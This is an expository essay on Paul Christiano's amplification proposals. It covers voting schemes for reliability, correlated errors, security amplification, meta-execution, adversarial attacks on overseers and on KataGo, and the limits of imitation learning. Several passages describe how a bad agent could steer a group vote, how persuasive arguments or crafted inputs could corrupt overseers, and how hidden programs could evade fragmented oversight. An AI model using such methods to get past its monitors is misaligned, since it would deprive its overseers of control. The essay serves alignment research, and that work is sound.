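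He saw one natural method, and wrote that if no variant of it worked, he wasn't sure what else to try. For a single decision it goes like this:

1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three agents are good, the action is good. If two or three are bad, they control the vote, which happens with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. In the best case, two good agents always prevail over one bad agent, so these are the only failures. The vote then makes failure about 34 times rarer, and the chance that any of ten calls to the improved agent fails is about 0.3 per cent, lower than the 1 per cent for one call to the original agent.

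Most of the risk lies in the remaining case, with one bad agent and two good ones, which comes up 2.9 per cent of the time. If the group chose a proposal at random, the bad agent would win a third of the time in this case, and the overall failure rate would stay at about 1 per cent. Christiano hoped that good agents could recognise each other, or good actions, somewhat better than chance. Any real advantage would lower the failure rate slightly, and repeating the procedure could lower it much further. He added the vote to his public implementation of ALBA and moved the issue from a list headed "FIXME: will fail" to one headed "TODO: needs improvement".

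### How often one bad agent can win

Christiano didn't say how large the good agents' advantage has to be. The following calculation is an illustration and not his own. Let q be the chance that a single bad agent gets its way against two good ones. Assume that agents fail independently, that two bad agents always win, that three good agents never fail, and that one failure in ten calls still spoils the answer. The failure rate after the vote is

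δ = 3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

With ε at 1 per cent, this gives:

| q | Failure rate after the vote | Failure rate after ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 2.4% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 33% (no better than chance) | 1.0% | 9.7% |

When q is 10 per cent, the failure rate grows over the round even though the good agents win nine contests out of ten. The vote cuts the rate to a third of its starting value, but the next ten calls raise it to 3.2 per cent. For the rate to end the round where it started, q has to be about 2.4 per cent.

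More voting can make up for a weaker advantage. If three groups of three agents each reach a decision, and a second vote with the same q of 10 per cent chooses among the three decisions, the failure rate falls to 0.10 per cent. Over ten calls it rises to 0.99 per cent, just under the starting rate. Each decision then requires nine agents and two rounds of argument. The calculation also assumes that winning the first vote doesn't make a bad proposal more persuasive.

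Nobody has measured q for Christiano's procedure, but experiments with groups of language models suggest it can be large. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), researchers gave one agent misinformation about a news article and told it to take an opposing stance, while the other agents received true but incomplete evidence. After discussion, 58.9 per cent of the final outputs contained the misinformation, although the model behind the agents had correctly identified all of it when shown the full article. This isn't a direct estimate of q, because an output can contain a falsehood without adopting the bad agent's whole position, and because the honest agents couldn't look up the article, though partial evidence is also normal in iterated amplification.

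### Why ordinary error correction doesn't carry over

Computer engineers' standard remedy for unreliable parts is to run a calculation three times and take the majority result, which triples the computation and cuts the error rate from ε to roughly 3ε². Christiano explained why he couldn't simply use this remedy, and said that a formal version of reliability amplification, as he had stated the problem, would turn out to be impossible without extra assumptions.

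The majority rule relies on all the working copies producing the same correct result. A request for a transit plan has many good answers, and three good agents may give three different ones. Christiano describes an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree, voting can't identify the bad answer or bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. The discussion before the vote is meant to produce this agreement.

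Discussion works only if the agents are about equally able. If each of three agents has a large chance of being a friendly human and a small chance ε of being a malicious superintelligence, two humans will sometimes have to settle a question with a superintelligence, which would probably dominate. It could do so without winning the vote for its own proposal, by supporting whichever of the two honest proposals contained a flaw too subtle for the humans to notice. The chance that at least one of the three agents is bad is about 3ε, so adding agents also gives a clever adversary more chances to take part.

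Arguing also leaves each agent less time to think about its own proposal, because it has to criticise the others' proposals within the same time limit. Ordinary computers don't have this problem, because each of the three copies does exactly the work that one copy would have done. Christiano didn't know whether the lost thinking time could be offset.

A task that takes many steps raises a further difficulty. Suppose three agents are designing a transit system, and each proposes a first line that makes sense only as part of its own plan for the whole city. If the group picks one of these lines and the agent who proposed it fails at the next step, the other two can't take over, because they don't have its plan. Christiano therefore required the agents to develop a shared version of any private plan or notes that one of them could have made. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to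 do this, provided that the third could judge between them if one later failed. He said this was a stronger requirement than a single decision needs, and gave no method for meeting it.

### When a round makes net progress

Capability amplification makes an agent more capable but less reliable, while reliability amplification makes it more reliable but less capable. Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both capability and reliability overall.

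He expressed the condition with four quantities. A round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′. A round of reliability amplification divides the error rate by R and takes away Δ of capability. Since the factors multiply, undoing the damage from one round of capability amplification takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, and each costs Δ. The scheme makes progress if the gain is larger than this cost, or

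Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Each round has to gain more capability per unit of reliability lost (measured in logarithms) than it gives up to regain that unit. In the example above, ten calls multiply the error rate by about ten, and a vote with q at 10 per cent divides it by about three. Each round therefore needs about two votes, so a vote can use up at most about half the capability that the round adds.

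The prospects would be much better if a vote reduced errors more than proportionally, from ε to about 3ε². Suppose that recovering the capability lost in one vote takes three rounds of ten calls, which together multiply the error rate by about 1,000. The final rate is then about 3,000ε². An agent that starts at 0.01 per cent ends at 0.003 per cent, while one that starts at 1 per cent ends at about 30 per cent. The agent improves only if it starts below one failure in 3,000. Christiano argued more generally that the number of rounds needed to recover the lost capability doesn't depend on ε, so the final error rate is always lower than ε when ε is small enough.

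He called this reduction "basically the 'best case'", since it requires two good agents to always reach the right consensus. He thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely. Reliability can't improve without limit, because the human and the learning method can also fail. The whole procedure also has to use few enough resources to provide a training signal. He judged the condition for net progress "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

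Christiano treated capability amplification and reliability amplification as separate problems because, he pointed out, a method of capability amplification that never lost reliability would be strictly harder to design than reliability amplification. He thought that building an aligned agent out of weaker ones was a plausible strategy if reliability amplification worked, but that if it didn't work well, "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem" for any such attempt.

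Errors would matter less if the system could notice and correct them, and Christiano partly relied on this. In *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 post inviting objections to his scheme, he acknowledged that corrigibility may not give the robustness to prediction errors he was counting on, or may not survive amplification.

### Failures that the copies share

A reader of the reissued post objected that the vote relies on the agents failing independently, since combining three identical agents is useless. Another reader asked what causes the failures. If a particular input causes them, it will probably affect all three agents. If the inputs are so simple that they never cause a failure, it's hard to see why there would be any failure rate to reduce. The question doesn't arise in Christiano's model because each agent is drawn separately from a distribution. In practice, the obvious way to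 get three agents is to run one trained network three times, which gives three copies with the same parameters that differ only in the random choices they make while producing their answers.

Even a modest overlap in failures limits what voting can do. Suppose that with probability ρ all the voters succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they fail independently. The failure rate then can't fall below ρε, however many voters there are. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) illustrates this with a bookkeeping task on which a single sample fails 5.5 per cent of the time. If ρ is 12 per cent, no number of votes brings the rate below about 0.7 per cent. The same formula applies to Christiano's setting. With ε at 1 per cent and ten calls per round, three voters break even only if ρ is below about 7 per cent, even with q at zero. With unlimited voters, ρ must still be below 10 per cent.

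Some designers of voting schemes start by assuming that this problem doesn't exist. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that splits business tasks into small actions and has several model runs vote on each. Its analysis first assumes that runs with different random seeds fail independently, and relaxes this only later. Different seeds help with errors that come from unlucky sampling, but not with errors that come from something the model has learned wrongly.

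Even different models seem to share learned errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Weaker models' votes may account for part of that gap. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model was usually right. Three copies of one model would presumably share more misconceptions than 15 different models.

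Voting also helps less when a task has many steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), researchers ran language-model agents several times on the same tasks and took the majority of the final answers. This added at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 5 to 17 points in earlier work on questions answered in one step. An early wrong action tended to set the agent on a wrong course, and separate runs made the same early mistake. Checking whether the runs agreed was more useful. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the system declined to answer roughly four questions in ten. The check also missed some failures, because the agent gave the same wrong answer every time on 5.5 to 10 per cent of tasks.

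*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) surveys results and reports moderate evidence that one error makes later errors more likely. This wouldn't change the 9.6 per cent figure, because an answer is already counted as spoiled after its first failure. But it makes recovery harder, because voters at a later step all start from the same work, which already contains the error.

### A million steps without an error

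*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In it, language models carried out 1,048,575 steps in a row without an error. The system, MAKER, gives each step to a separate agent and settles it by a vote.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, and the experiment used 20 disks. In earlier tests, single models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply with more.

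MAKER samples answers to a step until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the step comes out wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

When p is 99 per cent, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in 970,000 steps, so the full task would probably contain at least one error. A lead of four leaves about one in 96 million, so the full task fails only about 1 per cent of the time. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, but it made so few mistakes per step that a lead of three was enough.

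So under favourable conditions, voting can stop small errors from building up, at a reasonable cost. The way the task was set up met most of Christiano's conditions. Each prompt contained the full strategy for solving the puzzle, which left one correct move per step. Voters who were right therefore agreed, and the program only had to check that their answers matched exactly. No agent was much cleverer than the others, because all of them were the same model. Each one answered alone, so they spent no time arguing and no bad agent could persuade the others. No agent needed a private plan, because the strategy was in the prompt and each agent passed the complete position of the disks to the next.

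The only condition the researchers had to test was that errors were independent. They ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That is encouraging, but a sample this size could easily miss a shared failure that affects one step in 10,000, and the full task would contain about a hundred such steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but the number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number of shared errors, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues think discarding these answers may be critical to the method's success on long tasks. They describe correlated errors as an open problem in machine learning,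 and note that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of when checking keeps errors from accumulating, and finds that MAKER has the recommended structure. The theory leaves out open debate between language models, because a message in such a debate can be persuasive but wrong. Christiano's three agents face this risk. They have to talk because their tasks have many acceptable answers, and a bad agent can then try to persuade the others.

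Meyerson and colleagues distinguish coming up with a plan from executing it, and their main experiment tests only the execution. They have also begun work on a more general version, in which some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals. This version gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. They expect voting on ideas to be harder than voting on moves, because two good ideas rarely match exactly and some uncertainty at each step may be impossible to remove.

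## Inputs that make every copy fail

Voting kept MAKER's million-step calculation free of errors because the model's mistakes were mostly random. When one run got a step wrong, another usually got it right. But some inputs may cause the same agent to fail every time.

Suppose that an input makes an agent fail with probability p, that three copies vote, and that any two bad copies control the result. In the best case for voting, where one bad copy never wins, the group fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is far below p when p is small. Voting changes nothing when p is 50 per cent, and it makes failure more likely on the most dangerous inputs, where p is higher. If p is 90 per cent, the group fails 97 per cent of the time.

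In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to destroy the world. A large group of copies of him could cope with that, because very few of them would feel it on the same day. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group, it will also persuade every other copy that sees it. He calls this an attack. In a conversation by text, an attack is a series of messages after which the agent stops cooperating with the person it is talking to.

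### Security as the difficulty of finding an attack

On 26 October 2016, six days after his post on reliability, Christiano gave the name "security amplification" to the problem of defending against such inputs. The task is to use a policy A, along with any other available tools, to implement a significantly more secure policy A⁺.

Christiano thought it more meaningful to measure security by how hard a bad input is to find than by the share of all inputs that are bad. A single bad input among trillions matters a great deal if an attacker can work out what it is, but hardly at all otherwise. He hoped that each round would multiply the difficulty. For example, if finding an attack on the first agent takes a thousand attempts, and each round makes the search ten times longer, an attacker needs a billion attempts after six rounds.

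The weaknesses Christiano had in mind come from people. A person can judge badly because of trickery, threats, a fault in the software that collects the judgement, or something so strange that nobody anticipated it. A model that imitates people well will also imitate these bad judgements. A model trained to earn human approval has a similar problem, because if it searches hard enough for approval, it is likely to find inputs on which people approve of things they shouldn't. Security amplification is meant to remove these inherited weaknesses over many rounds, with distillation between rounds to limit the computation needed. The agents don't need to become more capable in the process. Even if security amplification succeeded completely, the flaws that training introduces would remain, and Christiano treated those as a separate problem.

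He thought solving this problem would bring a large benefit. If a weak but aligned agent were secure enough, developers could use it to score the results of an enormous search, and the search wouldn't find outputs that fool it. In section 2's terms, this would remove one of the ways a team of aligned agents can set up a process that isn't aligned.

### How the problem got its name

Christiano was not very worried about malicious inputs when he set out ALBA in February 2016. By October they had become a separate research problem. An exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, shows some of the reasoning from the months between.

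Dai said he hoped that controlling AI would not literally require systems that withstand adversarial inputs. The two ways he knew of to secure a computer system were to prove it secure or to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of the attacker, which would be hard to write. The second method fails if the attacker is even slightly cleverer than the defenders.

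Christiano replied that he would be satisfied with a system that could resist attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. A much smarter attacker could always find a way in, for example by breaking into the building. He thought the only serious candidate for achieving this was adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that cause failures and developers train the system on them. Dai objected that this would fix only the kinds of weakness the red team could find, and that the human judge it relies on to recognise catastrophic failures will miss some.

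Christiano said he didn't have a solution "or anything close", but he saw a plausible approach, which was to amplify robustness the way he hoped to amplify capability and reliability, making bad inputs rarer in each round. He then wrote the post on security amplification and another on the method he proposed to use.

### Meta-execution

In the method Christiano called meta-execution, many copies of an agent process an input, and each copy sees only a small part of it. The copies exchange messages made of text and pointers, which are labels such as [blue] that stand for other messages or for agents. An agent that receives "the sentence with the list of words [blue]" is told that there is a list but sees the words only if it follows the pointer.

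The process starts with one agent and one message, which contains the question of what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The agent can follow a pointer and read what is there, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or write its own reply and finish. Agents mostly pass pointers to other agents without following them.

Suppose an agent has to find the smallest item in "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]". It asks a second agent for the smallest item in [purple] and gets back the pointer [black]. It then asks a third agent whether [green] or [black] is smaller and returns the pointer that agent names, so the first agent completes the task without seeing any item on the list.

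Messages never change once written. Asking an agent a question leaves the original agent as it was and creates a second version that remembers the exchange. Christiano chose this arrangement, which resembles the programming language Lisp, so that an agent needs to know only what would be a helpful answer to the message it has received. If agents could alter shared data, each would also have to know how all the others meant to use it.

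Each computation has a budget of, say, a billion operations. Reading an object or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must give the recipient part of its budget. When an agent runs out, it must reply immediately. The last step turns the first agent's reply into an action by asking for one small piece at a time, such as the first character of the output, until only yes-or-no questions remain.

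Meta-execution might improve security if an attacker who controls the outside input doesn't control how the agents divide it up or word their messages to each other. Only a few agents look at raw fragments of the input, and the rest read text that other agents composed. Christiano's biggest doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving alignment. If it could, he thought it had a reasonable chance of also improving security, though he expected this to be hard to verify.

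### Three hypothetical weaknesses

Christiano tried the method on three imaginary weaknesses, looking for an obstruction (a kind of attack that does not get much harder after a round of amplification). He warned that he had no convincing argument that meta-execution would deal with any of them.

In the first case, the agent fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". A sufficiently amplified agent might discover the phrase and avoid it, but Christiano ruled this out as a solution. The method has to protect weak agents against attackers smarter than they are, so it must work without anyone knowing what the weakness is.

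Under meta-execution, one agent receives the sentence that contains the phrase as "the string with list of characters [x]" and has others divide it into words, each represented by a copy that has seen only that word. Other agents then build up the meaning. One handles the assertion that [x] has property [y], another knows that [y] means not having property [z], and another knows that [z] means performing some action [w]. The system could perhaps understand the sentence even though no agent has seen its words together.

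The agents must still write to each other, and one of them may write the phrase by chance. Christiano suggested that they choose their wording partly at random. An attacker then has to create a situation in which an agent is likely to write the phrase despite trying to be unpredictable. Voting can handle occasional accidental uses, because those failures are random. None of this helps if the phrase is as common as "one more", and Christiano thought an agent with that weakness was too insecure to start from.

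Reading every message word by word would be very slow. The rounds are supposed to spread out the work, so that the team can divide a thousand-word message into sentences and give them to an agent that learned to handle sentences safely in an earlier round.

The second weakness is that people can be persuaded by arguments that shouldn't persuade them. Human arguments may on average make the agent's beliefs more accurate, but arguments from a much greater intelligence could perhaps convince it of almost anything. Handling words carefully doesn't protect against this, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. The agents would have to judge it without absorbing it, by deciding how to treat a question of the form "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" Christiano thought people could devise procedures at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition,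 and that experiments could settle the question.

Whether such a procedure is safer depends on what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. According to Christiano, a person has misjudged an argument if they would not think it should have persuaded them once they fully understood how it did. Reviewing how they reached their judgement should therefore expose many bad arguments. But an attacker might construct an argument that still convinces a person when they review how they judged it, when they review that review, and so on without end. Such an argument, a fixed point of the review process, would defeat the method, because no number of rounds of amplification could make an attack harder to find than this one argument.

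Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that a person would accept at every level of review. He also doubted that such an argument would deserve to be called unreasonable, since the person would be accepting it for reasons they endorse. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 make the possibility less remote, though they aren't quite an example. Almost every step in an obfuscated argument passes inspection, and so does the judge's record of inspecting the steps. A judge who knows the tactic can refuse to be persuaded, but then has to refuse many honest arguments too.

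The third weakness is intuitions that a person can't break down. Someone may be able to answer certain questions within twenty seconds without being able to say anything about how, and a few of those answers may be terrible even if most are good. Christiano's example is a person who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and answers irrationally. An attacker could build an argument that depends entirely on one of these bad intuitions. Christiano proposed testing an intuition by changing the argument around it, and wrote that if an answer passed every test, it was unclear why it should count as a vulnerability.

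In both of the last two cases, part of his defence is that an apparent attack that survives all scrutiny may not be one. For intuitions, he thought it plausible, though not obvious, that one could then stop worrying. But this does little to protect a training scheme. If a person harms the user because of an argument they endorse on reflection, the user is still harmed, and the next agent learns to do the same.

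### Keeping every question below the danger level

*Universality and security amplification* replaces the examples with a general argument. It assigns every question a complexity k. The simplest attack on one individual has complexity k_A, and the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to divide further, have complexity k₀. Christiano hopes that k_A > k₀. If so, a group can divide a question at or above k_A into pieces that are all below k_A and therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Building groups out of groups then raises that complexity until no feasible attack remains.

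To define complexity, he imagines asking someone to produce questions at random by whatever harmless method they like. If this process produces the question Q with probability µ(Q), then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a question is complex if one would wait a long time for it to turn up. Half of the time, the person first thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. This makes subquestions likely to be simpler than the questions they come from. "When did [a] happen?" could come up in asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and every such origin adds to its probability. If each question gives rise to N subquestions, then

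µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that lead to Q′. With N at 16, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as nobody could guess the parent from it with a probability above 1 in 32. It has to leave out about five bits of information. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and invited others to find a better one.

He also estimated how safe simple questions are. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He expected people looking for dangerous questions to find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often as people writing questions at random. Ten people searching for a year or so could therefore find about as many attacks as something like 100 million (10⁸) random questions would turn up. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions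 contain no attack on a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming the same about 10³⁰. He did not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

A group of agents can go wrong even when no member is attacked. One agent may ask what the user wants and receive an account of the user's values, and another may then ask which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems innocent, but together they set up a search for whatever scores highest on an account that may be mistaken, and the agents have no reason to let the user correct it. Christiano wrote that the human at the centre of the scheme would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this, and that being sensible would not be enough. He expected it to go well only because he expected theoretical progress on the question.

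At some point he added a note to the October 2016 post, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why there. One possible reason is the problem of the two innocent questions, which dividing the input more finely does not prevent, but this is an inference from his other writing.

### Programs that no single agent can see

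A reader who responded to Christiano's 2018 invitation to criticise the scheme argued that protecting each agent might not protect the system, because meta-execution can in principle run any computer program. For example, agents could simulate a Turing machine by keeping its tape of symbols behind one pointer and its current position on the tape behind another, and carrying out one step at a time.

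The designers could try to build a system that never does this, but the reader doubted that they could build one useful enough to answer general questions. Many systems can run arbitrary programs even though nobody designed them to. For example, attackers who can influence only the order in which existing pieces of a program run have made it perform computations of their choosing. An input to meta-execution might likewise act as a program that the agents carry out one harmless step at a time. It could produce any output without any agent seeing anything suspicious.

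William Saunders, another alignment researcher, suggested that designers might have to accept that the system can run arbitrary programs, and hope that malicious ones are hard to find. Showing each agent less can make it more secure, but it also makes malicious inputs harder for the system to notice, so the system as a whole may become less secure.

The objection has the same form as Yudkowsky's version of the Chinese room, except that here the program comes from an attacker. It does not show that attacks are easy to find, and Christiano's definition measures how hard they are to find. An ordinary computer can also run a hostile program without harm if nothing acts on the output. Still, *The Deliberative Illusion* provides some recent evidence for Saunders's point. In its experiments, groups of agents that each held part of the evidence often repeated misinformation that a single model could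 identify when it read the whole article. The match is only partial because the misinformation came from a member of the group rather than an outside input.

### How much the overseer should see

Saunders concluded in 2018 that people were using one name for two different schemes. In the first, which he called high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and may look at as much of it as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may respond only to inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along unread. Using Christiano's numbers, Saunders worked out that a set of between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey image.

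With a set that small, developers could record the person's response to every possible input and replace the person with the resulting table. Any reason to doubt that a huge number of look-ups in a fixed table could accomplish a task is therefore also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

High-bandwidth oversight keeps human common sense, and some version of it could have been built at the time. But one corrupted copy can corrupt others, and this risk grows with the number of copies. Low-bandwidth oversight is meant to remove that risk, but it makes the system less capable. Saunders thought low-bandwidth oversight also brought back hard theoretical problems, because people would have to spell out in advance how to reason, even about philosophical questions that a person with a whole day could think through. He described it as a scheme in which people work out explicit reasoning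 and the AI learns from it, and said he had become more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

Dai gave the standard example of the lost ability, a bilingual person who has learned to translate from many examples but can use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. They can't list what they know, so the task can't be divided among people who each see one or two words. Christiano accepted the example and proposed dividing such tasks anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He called what remains an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

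He thought this might be acceptable if enough copies of the impoverished overseer could still become arbitrarily capable in other ways. Such a system could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, and store what it learned. If that worked, the simple questions would form a core from which any amount of sophisticated reasoning could be built. He thought that if amplification worked well at all, it was equally likely to use a core that people understand or a messy one learned from humans.

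He had a little evidence that dividing tasks this finely is less limiting than it seems. In three rounds of a game, two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed and supported their claims with simpler ones. "It's a cat because it has pointy ears" led to claims about lines and angles, and finally to the colour of a single pixel, which the judge was allowed to see. He thought the honest side won easily, which suggested that a team could recognise a picture that none of its members had seen. But three rounds is a small sample, and pictures suit the method because a pixel can settle each dispute, while disputes about translation have no such end point.

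Outside help also brings back the danger that low-bandwidth oversight was supposed to remove. An attack that works on an overseer may also work on a human translator, and the system would then learn from the corrupted translator. Christiano agreed that the problem was real but said it was not the one he was trying to solve. He argued that people who consult an unreliable source face it whether or not they use AI, and that he was trying only to match particular training methods such as reinforcement learning. A participant in the prize discussion found this unsatisfying because a rival could run the same scheme with larger pieces and get better results. Developers would then have to choose between the safety of small pieces and the performance of large ones.

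Dai thought the loss might extend to alignment. Being helpful may be like translating, a skill that people can apply to a whole request but can't put into words. An overseer that sees only fragments would then take instructions too literally and misjudge what the user wants. Learning from people outside would raise the same problem, because large pieces of information could corrupt the teacher and small ones would leave out what the overseer needs to learn. Christiano replied that misunderstanding a user is a failure of competence. The scheme has to prevent an agent from deliberately undermining the user's control, which he thought required much less knowledge. According to Saunders, he also thought that high-bandwidth oversight might be made safe by training the final agent to behave well on the worst inputs, even if its overseer remained open to attack.

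### Attacks on trained systems

Later work in machine learning gives little reason to expect systems to become secure without special effort. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the best guess of researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine learning system then used for a non-trivial task. Language models remained exploitable even after considerable adversarial training, the method Christiano had called the only serious candidate. The researchers put the chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transforms society at 20 per cent, and the chance that nobody ever would at 35 per cent.

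Their work on Go comes closest to a test of Christiano's hope, because search corresponds to amplification in Cotra's comparison with AlphaGo Zero. They trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation that went into training KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Letting KataGo search further made it harder to exploit, as Christiano would have wished, but the researchers could still exploit it at up to 10 million search steps, far more than superhuman play requires. The experiment does not test hiding parts of the input, since the search always has the whole board available.

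FAR.AI rated the risk for the imitation-based form of iterated amplification as medium, lower than for methods that reward a system for pleasing a trained judge. An agent that consults copies of itself has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But it may also know its own weaknesses unusually well, and a single bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. The researchers connected this last danger with security amplification. They put more hope in alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components than in making the components secure.

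Some years later, a reader of the reissued post found only one passing use of "security amplification" or "meta-execution" on LessWrong in the previous three years. The reader asked whether people had stopped thinking the problem was important, had run out of ideas or were too few. Christiano didn't answer, but another reader said that the two approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy would not necessarily behave well.

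## The limits and the cost of imitating people

The simplest way to get well-behaved agents for the bureaucracy would be to train a model to copy people. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, because it would do whatever that person would do. Yudkowsky rejected most of Christiano's scheme but found this idea exciting. A system that learns to win a person's approval may find ways of winning it that the person would never have used, whereas an exact copy has no more reason to look for them than the person has. Yudkowsky said he would be content to give Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back, and an exact copy of Christiano would deserve the same trust.

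Christiano had more doubts about imitation than his critic Yudkowsky expected. He had described its weaknesses in earlier essays, and in 2018 he told Yudkowsky that he wasn't relying on perfect copies of people.

### The robot that copies best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano discusses a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Three obvious objections didn't worry him much. Nobody is ever in an AI's situation, but a person can operate the machine by remote control, and the model can learn to predict those commands from its own sensor readings. If people are bad at the task, the model can imitate a person who has help from another AI. And if predicting a person seems an indirect way to plan, the model can use an ordinary planning algorithm to work out what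 the person would plan.

He was more worried about machines that can't do what the person does. Suppose that a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and that in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. A robot that always fails behaves like the person in 5 per cent of trials, and one that always stacks slowly never does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour Q departs from the person's behaviour P, favours the same robot:

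D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x) / P(x))

This is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for the robot that always fails, but infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Training for the closest match therefore produces a robot that never finishes a tower.

The user wants a slow success, which the person's behaviour doesn't include. Christiano saw no easy and principled way to fix this. He concluded that training an imitator doesn't guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do", since the result depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. The obvious response is to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. He thought this sensible, but it brings back some of the dangers that imitation was supposed to avoid.

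In every round of iterated amplification, the overseer has to be more capable than the agent it trains for oversight to be safe. An agent generally can't copy something more capable than itself, so it is unlikely to imitate the overseer exactly.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano tries to fix this by having the person act in a way that the learner can copy. The person and the learner each do the same task, and an evaluator, another trained model, guesses whose work is whose. The learner gains a point when the evaluator guesses wrong and loses one when it guesses right, so it learns to pass for the person. The person must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for the learner. In the block example, the person would slow down to a pace the robot can manage, which would give the robot a success to copy.

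The learner can learn a task by imitating a person only if both can do the task in ways that the evaluator can't tell apart. Christiano calls this shared ability the intersection. If the person can move only by walking and the learner is a robot that can move only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. More exactly, the method fails when the evaluator can sort the ways of doing the task into two groups, one where the person can't find any and one where the learner can't.

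No part of the game rewards the learner for its effects on the world. Only the person chooses actions for their consequences, and Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But the method takes a lot of human work, because the person has to understand the evaluator's judgements well enough to get around them, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Even after training, the system would sometimes have to wait before acting while a person studied the situation and prepared a rival action for the evaluator to compare. The intersection may also be much weaker than the learner, and further rounds of amplification would have to make up the difference. Christiano was less sure that this would work than for agents trained on approval, and in a later post he wasn't sure that the method could work at all.

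### X and only X

Yudkowsky valued imitation because it would avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate on scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward the AI for good results. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Testing can show that the program does X, in this case solving cubes, but not that the AI optimised it for X alone, with no hidden purpose Y.

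A careless team can turn the test for X into a reward and start training at once, while a careful team must first solve new problems. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a project.

Exact imitation would remove the problem, because the copy's work would have exactly the properties of the person's work. If the person wouldn't hide a transmitter in the program, the copy wouldn't either. Christiano agreed, but he thought perfect imitation implausible and said it was "not how my approach hopes to get around" the problem. He also described the danger differently, saying that reinforcement learning optimises an agent only for one goal but is liable to produce an agent that pursues a different one.

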